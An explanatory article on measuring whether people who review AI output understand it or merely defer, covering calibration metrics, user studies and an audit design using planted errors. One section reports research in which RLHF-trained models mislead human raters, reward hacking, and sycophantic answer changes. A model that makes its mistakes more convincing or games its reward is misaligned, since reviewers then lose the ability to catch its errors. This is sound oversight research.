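Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and three reviewers estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The first says 75% every time. The second says 90% for 80 answers, 72 of them right, and 15% for the other 20, 3 of them right. The third says 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one, a pattern that *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses as an extreme case.

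| Reviewer | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.1875 | 0.0975 |
| 100% or 99% | 0.2450 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.2450 |

Calibration alone is not evidence of understanding. The first two reviewers are both perfectly calibrated. When the first says 75%, the AI is right 75% of the time, and when the second says 90% or 15%, it is right 90% or 15% of the time. But the first reviewer could have produced her numbers from the AI's track record without reading any answers. Her strategy is the probabilistic equivalent of always accepting the AI's output.

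The second reviewer's ratings help the team separate right answers from wrong ones. If the team accepts only the 80 answers she rated at 90%, the share of wrong answers falls from 25% to 10%, and the team loses 3 of the 75 right ones. The first reviewer's ratings can't help the team choose which answers to accept. AI models have the same problem with their confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model that would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

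The third reviewer has the worst Brier score but separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Once the team knows her habits, it can treat her 99% as a rejection. Anyone who has a reviewer's record can easily correct for miscalibration, but no arithmetic can add information that the reviewer's numbers lack. Without that record, a colleague who sees "99%" will naturally approve the change. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting calibration and discrimination alongside accuracy.

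A simpler measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, calculated as it was for planted errors but using the reviewer's stated probabilities instead of suspicion. The area is 0.5 for the first reviewer, 0.82 for the second and 1 for the third.

Brier scores from different queues aren't comparable. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, base uncertainty would be only 0.0475, so someone who knew nothing and always said 95% would score better than the second reviewer did. Reporting the share of base uncertainty that a reviewer removed helps. For the second reviewer, this is 1 − 0.0975/0.1875, or 48%.

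The area also depends on whether the probability is about the item or about the reviewer's verdict. Suppose the second reviewer accepts the 80 answers she rated at 90% and rejects the 20 she rated at 15%. She is then 90% sure of her acceptances and 85% sure of her rejections, and 89 of her 100 verdicts are correct. Her Brier score is still 0.0975, but the area falls from 0.82 to 0.54. She has already used most of what she knows to choose her verdicts, so her confidence in them barely separates the correct ones from the wrong ones. A team that wants to know whether she can tell good work from bad should ask how likely the work is to be correct, because asking about the verdict tests whether she knows when to get a second opinion.

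### Ten reasoning problems with an AI's help

AI companies often show a model's reasoning, partly so that users can judge whether to believe the answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested whether this makes people's confidence more accurate in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026). They gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and required them to consult an AI chatbot on each one. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another also saw a short summary of its reasoning. The last group saw the full reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and then had to press a button to see the answer.

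Participants rated their confidence in each of their own answers from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten they had got right.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
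| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, which both used GPT-5. Summaries made people trust the AI more but didn't help them solve more problems or judge their own performance more accurately.

The full-trace group did worse on almost every measure, but it used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available. Both models scored five out of ten on the chosen problems, so neither had an advantage in accuracy. But the models may still write differently and make different kinds of mistakes, and only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. The study therefore doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the lower scores.

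In every group, the average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 people would have got by leaving the slider at 50, mainly because they were overconfident. In the answer-only group, average confidence was about 81%, but people got about 62% of the problems right. They had some reason to estimate their overall performance accurately, since the researchers promised an extra 40 pence to anyone whose final estimate matched their score.

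Discrimination was weak too. The area was 0.59 in the answer-only and summary groups and 0.56 in the full-trace group, with no reliable difference. These figures concern people's confidence in their own answers, so they don't show whether people could tell good AI answers from bad ones. All three groups beat the AI's score of five. But if a reviewer had an area of 0.59, her confidence would be a poor guide to which of her verdicts needed a second look.

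The overestimate would probably be a different size in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately picked problems that the AI did badly on. People who reasonably expect a chatbot to get most of these problems right will overestimate their results when it fails on half of them.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how carefully they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when working with AI. Those who said they did this more were slightly more overconfident, and their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than other people's. The correlations were small, but they are a reason not to replace scored probabilities with a questionnaire about reviewing habits.

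### When longer explanations sound more reliable

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared people's confidence in an AI's answers with the model's own. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, which users don't normally see. The researchers extracted these probabilities for questions answered by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, then showed people the questions with the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

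The models' hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with areas under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the models' normal explanations, the area was only 0.59 to 0.60. So most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful didn't reach the reader. People were also generally too confident in the multiple-choice answers. With GPT-3.5, their probability estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no more accurate.

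The choice of questions may have exaggerated overconfidence here too, because the researchers included many on which the models were unsure. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. But this can't easily explain the gap in discrimination, since people and models faced the same questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the answers sounded and how long their explanations were. An answer could begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at spotting the wrong ones. The average area was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer may likewise feel surer about a change because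 its summary is long.

People also responded to the stated level of confidence, which suggests that matching it to the model's hidden probability could help. The researchers selected cases where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In these cases, people's probability estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the normal explanations.

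That would make an assistant more useful, but it would also make understanding harder to measure. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate when the wording matched, because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to improve on the AI. They had learned which answers to doubt without learning why those answers were wrong. If the shop's assistant says how sure it is and is usually right about that, the developer can discriminate well by repeating the assistant's stated confidence. High discrimination is therefore evidence of her own understanding only if she couldn't have got it from the assistant.

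These were mostly non-specialists using models that are now old. A developer who can read the code has other ways to judge a change.

### Confidence that comes from somewhere else

Programmers can be just as sure when they judge badly as when they judge well. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program if some condition doesn't hold. Programmers use them to check that code does what it should. Language models wrote the assertions in the study, and half of them were wrong.

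One example in the paper is a function that determines whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI's assertion compares only numbers that differ, so a list with the same number twice fails the check, even though two equal numbers are as close as they can be. The mistake is easy to miss because the line looks reasonable.

The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. In the terms used for planted errors, their catch rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Yet their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion. A colleague who saw a 4 could not have told whether the programmer was doing fairly well or no better than chance.

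Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Programmers rated their confidence from 0 to 5, and the average rose from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with a comment that described the assertion badly. Programmers who saw these poor comments also judged less accurately than those who saw exact ones. This is direct evidence that an AI's explanation can raise a reviewer's confidence without improving her judgment, although the ratings can't be scored as probabilities.

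An AI can affect people's confidence even after they stop using it. In an experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted other people's incomes, making 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and another 40 alone. While they worked with the AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and it stayed closer to that level when they worked alone again. The effect was smaller when people learned after each prediction whether it was right.

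A team can reduce copying by asking the developer for her probability before she reads the assistant's summary. Li and colleagues' result suggests that some copying will remain, because months of work with an assistant that always sounds certain could have raised her confidence in general. Showing her how often she was right when she answered 90% should help, since feedback weakened the effect in the experiment.

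The other outside influence is pressure to sound sure. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the developer cares more about the score than about the other consequences of her answer. If "60%" delays a release or comes up in her next performance review, she has good reason to write "95%". A fixed threshold makes this worse. If the platform blocks every change rated below 80%, reviewers who want to finish will soon learn to write 80%, and the numbers will be poor evidence of what they believe. It is better to respond to a low probability by asking what the reviewer doubts, and to keep individual scores out of decisions about pay.

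### How many judgments to collect

A single probability can't be shown to be right or wrong unless it is 0% or 100%, and even a short test often gives no usable score. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants took a six-question test and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve, which compares confidence in right and wrong answers and so requires at least one of each. They couldn't calculate it for 64 of the 146 people in the group that worked without AI, because those people got everything right or everything wrong.

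*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) provides the best evidence on how many judgments are enough. It examines 17 measures of how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. Rahnev scored each person separately on odd-numbered and even-numbered judgments, then correlated the two scores across people. The average correlation was 0.42 with 50 judgments, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Rahnev therefore recommends at least 100 judgments per person for comparing individuals and sees little benefit in going beyond 200. Fernandes and colleagues had ten per person, which is enough to compare large groups but not to assess individuals.

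Even 100 judgments may be too few to draw a lasting conclusion about a reviewer. When the same people returned on other days, their scores often changed, and no measure was highly stable even with 400 judgments a day. People's average confidence did stay the same. A developer who usually says 90% will probably go on saying 90%, whatever she is reviewing. The simpler measures, including the area, also rise sharply when the task is easier, so a team should compare reviewers only on the same items or equally difficult ones. These results come from laboratory tasks with two possible answers, and code review is likely to be less regular.

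The number of flawed items matters as much as the total. Suppose a reviewer's true area is 0.7 and she rates 100 changes. If 50 of them are flawed, the margin of error is about 0.10 either way. With 10 it is about 0.17, and with 3 it is about 0.30, so her measured area could be anywhere from about 0.4, which is worse than chance, to a perfect 1.0.

Checking calibration requires enough items at each level of confidence. If a reviewer gives 90% confidence to each of 20 changes, chance alone can move the share that are sound by about 13 points either way. Grouping nearby probabilities gives larger samples, but the result can depend on where the groups begin and end. Dimitriadis and colleagues sorted the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, into nine, ten or eleven equal ranges and got drastically different calibration results. Their solution is to base the groups on the data, merging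 neighbouring forecasts wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises. A review team can avoid most of the problem by having reviewers choose from only five or six probabilities.

Calibration and discrimination also need different mixes of changes. Measuring discrimination requires many flawed changes, ideally about half the set. But a developer who normally finds flaws in 3% of changes will assume a change is probably fine, so in such a test she will look badly overconfident even if her probabilities suit her normal work. It makes sense to measure discrimination in a separate session of 100 or more changes, and calibration on a sample from the ordinary queue, pooled across the team if no single reviewer has enough changes.

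## Separating understanding from deference to the AI

Suppose the developer at the online shop judges 100 changes with her assistant's help and gets 80 right. If the always-accept baseline is also 80, her whole score may come from the assistant. To find out what she contributes, the team has to know what she thought before the assistant helped her and what she does when the assistant is wrong.

### Recording a verdict before and after help

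The test has four steps:

1. The developer reads the change without the assistant's summary and records a provisional verdict and her reason.
2. She reads the summary and records a final verdict. The team keeps a copy of what the assistant told her.
3. The team compares her final score with her first score and with the always-accept baseline.
4. The team reports her final verdicts separately for changes the assistant judged correctly and changes it judged wrongly.

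In this invented example, she and a colleague look identical until the last step:

| Correct verdicts | The developer | Her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Before help, all 100 changes | 60 | 60 |
| After help, all 100 changes | 80 | 80 |
| After help, assistant right (80 changes) | 80 | 70 |
| After help, assistant wrong (20 changes) | 0 | 10 |

The developer and her colleague both improved by 20 points and match the always-accept baseline. But the developer agreed with the assistant every time, while her colleague corrected half of its mistakes and wrongly overruled it on ten other changes.

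The same split shows what it takes to beat the baseline. Let a be the share of items the AI gets right, R the share of its right answers that the reviewer accepts, and W the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. If each item has only two possible answers, her final score is

S = aR + (1 − a)W

A reviewer who accepts everything scores a. To do better, she needs

W > (1 − R) × a / (1 − a)

To be more accurate than an AI that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer has to reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she rejects its right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she has to reject wrong answers at more than 19 times that rate. A reviewer who is more accurate than the current assistant can therefore be less accurate than an improved version, even if her own skill stays the same.

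Reviewers' first verdicts matter most where they differ from the assistant's. A reviewer who switches to the assistant's verdict in nearly all of these cases, whether or not it is right, is deferring to the assistant, while one who switches mainly when the assistant is right has some way of telling when it is.

### Better than before, but worse than the AI

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this design with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each person saw.

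People scored 55% alone and 71% with help, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Without that third figure, the assistance would look like a clear success.

The paper's figures imply that participants ended up rejecting about 18% of the model's right answers and about 38% of its wrong ones (72 of 192). With that rate of wrongly rejected answers, they would have needed to reject more than 54% of the wrong ones to beat the baseline.

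Even the 38% overstates how well people saw through the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 40 of them, people had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, though it had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand, so those people may have been deferring too. Reviewers' conversations with the assistant can be checked for such cases if there is a copy of what it told them.

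Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

The same group's Brier scores were about 14% worse. The people who hadn't seen both arguments were more confident in the model's answers, which were usually right. Confidence scores can therefore reward deference, just as accuracy does.

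People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the person, but outperformed both when the person was better.

### Research that confirmed wrong answers

People in that experiment had about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second one. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

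After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the research helped somewhat, but it often didn't reveal the mistake.

The researchers suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A developer reviewing the faulty version of the payment change could easily do the same. She reads in the summary that the provider ignores repeated reference numbers, confirms this in the provider's documentation, and approves the change with more confidence. But the program creates a new number for each attempt, so this safeguard doesn't protect anyone. She should have looked for anything that would make the change unsafe.

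Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't help, as freelancers who had it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who had seen only GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Heavy deference would produce this pattern, since it pulls everyone towards the AI's 75%. The group was small, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, so the AI may not have held the best participants back. Even so, the average can stay the same when people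 leave much more of the thinking to the AI.

### Beating the AI with knowledge people already had

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people could get reliable answers from a model that knew more than they did but often made mistakes. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit.

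| Average score | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with the model beat the always-accept baseline by about ten points, even when the researchers got the best performance they could from the model. Only four people worked on each task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done better than the model when working alone.

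Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these conversations. People were more likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they sent the model at most one message than when they had a longer exchange. Perhaps they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole result. The exam questions had four options, so after the correction for guessing, someone who scores 57% alone knows about 43% of the answers. Suppose she keeps those answers and accepts the model's on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57% of these. Her score is then

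0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

That is what people actually scored. The calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they know the answers to, and that the model does as well on the remaining questions as on the full set, which is probably generous. But it shows that someone can beat both the model and their own unaided score without evaluating any of the model's arguments.

The length of the conversations is weaker evidence than it looks, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference. Participants answering those questions described asking the model for quotations and finding them in the text, which is a real check.

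Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the assisted and unassisted parts, so nobody can tell which answers people already knew. Recording people's answers to the same questions before and after assistance would have helped to separate understanding from deference.

Reviewers can reasonably rely on prior knowledge. If the developer knows that the shop's provider deletes reference numbers after a day and the assistant doesn't, she adds something valuable. But this advantage shrinks as AI systems learn more of what people know, so a reviewer who can also find the weak step in an argument has a better chance of remaining useful.

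### Arguments for and against the AI's answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), reports results separately for right and wrong AI answers. The participants had finished high school and judged an AI's answers to very difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what accompanied the answer.

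The paper gives people's overall accuracy and R, the share of right answers they accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, overall accuracy is the average of R and W, the share of wrong answers they rejected, so W = 2 × accuracy − R. The last column gives d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
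|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% | 0.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% | 0.5 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% | 0.3 |
| The full reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% | 0.5 |

Reasoning traces led people to accept more right answers but not to reject more wrong ones. Arguments for and against an answer led them to do both. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

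Their own figures don't support "only". People who saw the full trace were just as accurate, and their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about the same. The main difference is that they were readier to accept any answer. The greater caution of people who saw two-sided arguments is still a good reason to prefer that format for payment code, where a wrong approval does much more harm than a needless rejection.

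The study is also too small to rank the conditions. Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments. Acceptance of right answers rose 15 points with traces (margin of error about 13 points), and rejection of wrong answers rose about 6 points with two-sided arguments (margin of error about 14 points). The true margins are probably wider, because each person contributed several judgments.

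The result for two-sided arguments is more believable because Recchia and colleagues found something similar in a larger group. In both studies, seeing the case against the AI's answer seemed to help most when the AI was wrong. A team could reasonably have its assistant add the best case for rejecting each change, then check whether reviewers catch more flaws.

People's opinions were again a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation, but they rejected wrong answers least often when shown it. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgments were right.

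### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Recording a reviewer's first verdict measures deference and might also reduce it, because a reviewer who has already formed an opinion has something to compare with the AI's. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people working with AI did worse when it answered before they had tried the problem themselves. Another study from that year found that making people think first reduced their overreliance on AI.

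A recent medical trial found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended an answer for each. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they controlled its recommendations and made them less accurate in steps. The system was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

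Half the physicians saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the physicians were less accurate than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the decide-first group was before seeing the AI's advice. That group's unaided answers didn't get worse during the experiment, so the recordings hadn't become harder.

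In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The margin of error on this difference is about 14 points. The result makes a large benefit from deciding first unlikely, at least for this task, but it isn't good evidence that deciding first does harm.

The two groups accepted 48% and 35% of the wrong recommendations in that block. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites similar, older results from breast screening, where experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48% of a computer's wrong advice.

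Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues found that the decide-first group lost confidence in their own judgments sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told the physicians. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 86% of cases, so the physician should usually defer. The physicians erred by continuing to believe a figure that was no longer true, and they received no feedback that would have corrected this belief.

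The trial has other limits. Reliability always fell in the same order and much faster than it probably would in a hospital. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, which could have confused people as well as warned them.

The other studies also suggest that deciding first doesn't prevent deference. Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments stated a probability before seeing the AI's answer, and the teaching experts in the EduPanel study first scored each video alone. Both groups still accepted many wrong answers. But neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat.

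First verdicts are still worth collecting because they can show that an AI system has got worse, even if no individual notices. If physicians are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, their first answers should match its recommendations in about 74% of cases when it is 90% accurate. Agreement falls to 56% when the AI is 60% accurate, 50% when it is 50% accurate and 20% when it is always wrong. Someone who pooled the first answers of all 24 physicians could have spotted the fall without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. A software team can likewise track how often its reviewers' first verdicts agree with the assistant's.

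First verdicts take time, so a team may want them only for a random sample of changes. They are also less independent in code review than in diagnosis. The developer can avoid the assistant's summary, but an AI agent wrote the change itself, and she knows the agent presented it as finished. Recchia and colleagues warn that just knowing or guessing what an AI has concluded can bias the person checking it. To have a standard that didn't come from the agent, she could write down what a safe fix must do before she opens the code, such as charge the customer only once even if the provider's response gets lost.

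### When training rewards approval

So far, the AI's wrong answers have been ordinary mistakes, but they could be harder to catch if its training favoured mistakes that people accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that would get high ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both equally.

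In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
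|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' correctness. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't trying less hard. Those programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. For the question tasks, Wen and colleagues describe answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for the wrong conclusion.

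This influential evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found major bugs in the code. They argue that these made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They describe their counter-evidence as "not comprehensive", so ordinary RLHF may still have this effect.

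The criticism concerns how the researchers trained the models, not how people judged the results. People did accept far more wrong outputs from the trained models, so the study still shows that some training can make a model's mistakes much more convincing to reviewers. It doesn't show how often the training of commercial assistants has this effect.

Training for approval may also make a model back down too easily. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of models' answers, even though the question contains no information about whether the answer is right. The paper suggests that models learn from RLHF to treat the question as a sign of a mistake, although the researchers couldn't examine the models' internal workings. Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed something similar in 2022. Their model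 sometimes went along with their own misunderstandings.

This makes it harder to score reviewers who question their assistant. If the developer asks "Are you sure?" and the assistant withdraws its approval, she may reject a flawed change without finding anything wrong with it herself. As with planted errors, the team should also ask her where the flaw is.

One proposed remedy is to train a second model to criticise the first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this reduces reward hacking when the feedback comes from an AI model instead of people. In a further experiment, a critic trained with the correct answers as its guide learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. A team that adds an AI critic should therefore measure the errors its reviewers catch with the critic's help, as well as those the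 critic catches itself.

Catch rates measured with an older assistant may not apply to a new one, even if both are equally accurate, because the new one's mistakes may be more convincing. Planted errors can't reveal this, because no training has selected them for being convincing. After each major update, the team should test reviewers on a fresh sample of the assistant's real mistakes. If reviewers approve a larger share of its work than before, but experts find that the work is no more accurate, the assistant has become more persuasive.

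## Combining the measures in an audit of a review process

Suppose the online shop has ten developers who each spend two hours a day on review. With AI summaries, each developer reviews forty changes a day, at about three minutes per change, so the team reviews 2,000 a week. The shop wants to know how far it can rely on those reviews. No single measure is enough to determine that, so an audit applies several to the same queue.

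### Running the audit

The team first decides what reviewers have to understand about each type of change, and leaves out changes where a trusted automatic check is enough. It then takes these steps:

1. Sort the changes by how much harm a mistake could do, and draw a random sample from each group, taking a larger share of the riskier ones.
2. Add planted errors to the ordinary queue.
3. Ask for a probability that the change is sound along with each sampled verdict.
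4. Ask two or three comprehension or prediction questions about a random share of the sample, after the verdict but before the change goes live.
5. Give some changes, including some with planted errors, to another reviewer who can't see the assistant's summary or the original verdict.
6. Have an expert re-check some of the approvals and rejections.

The probability comes before the questions because trying to answer them can change how confident a reviewer feels.

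The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). At the shop, a flat 10% would mostly pick up harmless changes. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The team then has to weight the results by each group's share of all changes. If reviewers understand 60% of the 200 payment changes and 25% of the other 1,800, they understand 28.5% of all changes. A simple average of the two groups would give 42.5%.

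Official advice differs on where to plant errors. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends a "forced error" mode for test environments only, because a deliberate mistake in a live system could cause a real one. The EDPS checklist allows regular planted anomalies as long as they don't affect individuals or make operators perform worse. The right choice depends on the harm a missed error could do. In one of AESIA's examples, an insulin pump proposes a wrong dose to a doctor, and missing that error in live use could injure a patient. The shop's platform can block a planted change from being merged, so it is safe to plant errors in the live queue. Doing so also gives a more realistic catch rate, because people in a test environment expect errors.

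The expert can start with changes that one reviewer approved with the assistant and another rejected without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. This is sensible because overrides attract attention anyway, while deference is hard to tell apart from real agreement.

The expert should also confirm that the reviewer approved the version that went live. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented cases in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. A test of the lawyer's understanding would not have revealed that problem.

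### What the measures cost

The times in this table are rough estimates for a change about the size of the payment fix.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity records | Very fast or one-sided reviewing | Whether the verdicts were right | None |
| Self-rating | Doubts the reviewer is willing to admit | Gaps she hasn't noticed | Seconds |
| Planted errors | How often she stops flaws of that kind | Flaws nobody thought to plant | One ordinary review each |
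| Predicting the assistant's verdict | Whether she knows where it goes wrong | Whether she understands the change | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Comprehension questions | Whether she can work out what the change would do | Anything the questions don't cover | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Explanation in her own words | Why she thinks the change is safe | Whether she would look for a flaw unprompted | 5 to 10 minutes |
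| Changing the work | Whether she can use what she knows | Whether a failure comes from weak programming skill | Up to an hour |
| Stated probability | Whether she knows which changes to doubt | Her reasons for doubting them | Seconds |
| Review without the assistant | What she can do alone | How well she uses its help | One unaided review, perhaps 12 minutes |

Suppose the team plants 60 errors, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if the true catch rate is 20%. Reviewing them takes 3 hours. Questions about 100 changes take about 8 hours at five minutes each, and 40 reviews without the assistant take another 8. The total of about 19 hours would be almost a fifth of the team's 100 hours of review time in a single week, but only about 1.5% if spread over three months. Spreading it out also makes the planted errors rarer and harder to recognise.

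The shop also needs other people's time. If each planted error takes 20 minutes to write and check, 60 of them take 20 hours. Long explanations and coding tasks take too long for this routine audit, but they make sense once or twice a year for people who approve payment code.

### An invented example of rising throughput

Before the shop introduced AI summaries, the same ten developers reviewed ten changes a day each, or 500 a week. In this invented example, 5% of changes are flawed both before and after, and the audit produces these figures:

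| Each week | Before AI help | With AI help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 500 | 2,000 | 4 times as many |
| Changes understood | 400 (80%) | 600 (30%) | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes reviewed but not understood | 100 | 1,400 | 14 times as many |
| Flaws caught | 15 of 25 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.3 times as many |
| Flaws passed | 10 | 80 | 8 times as many |

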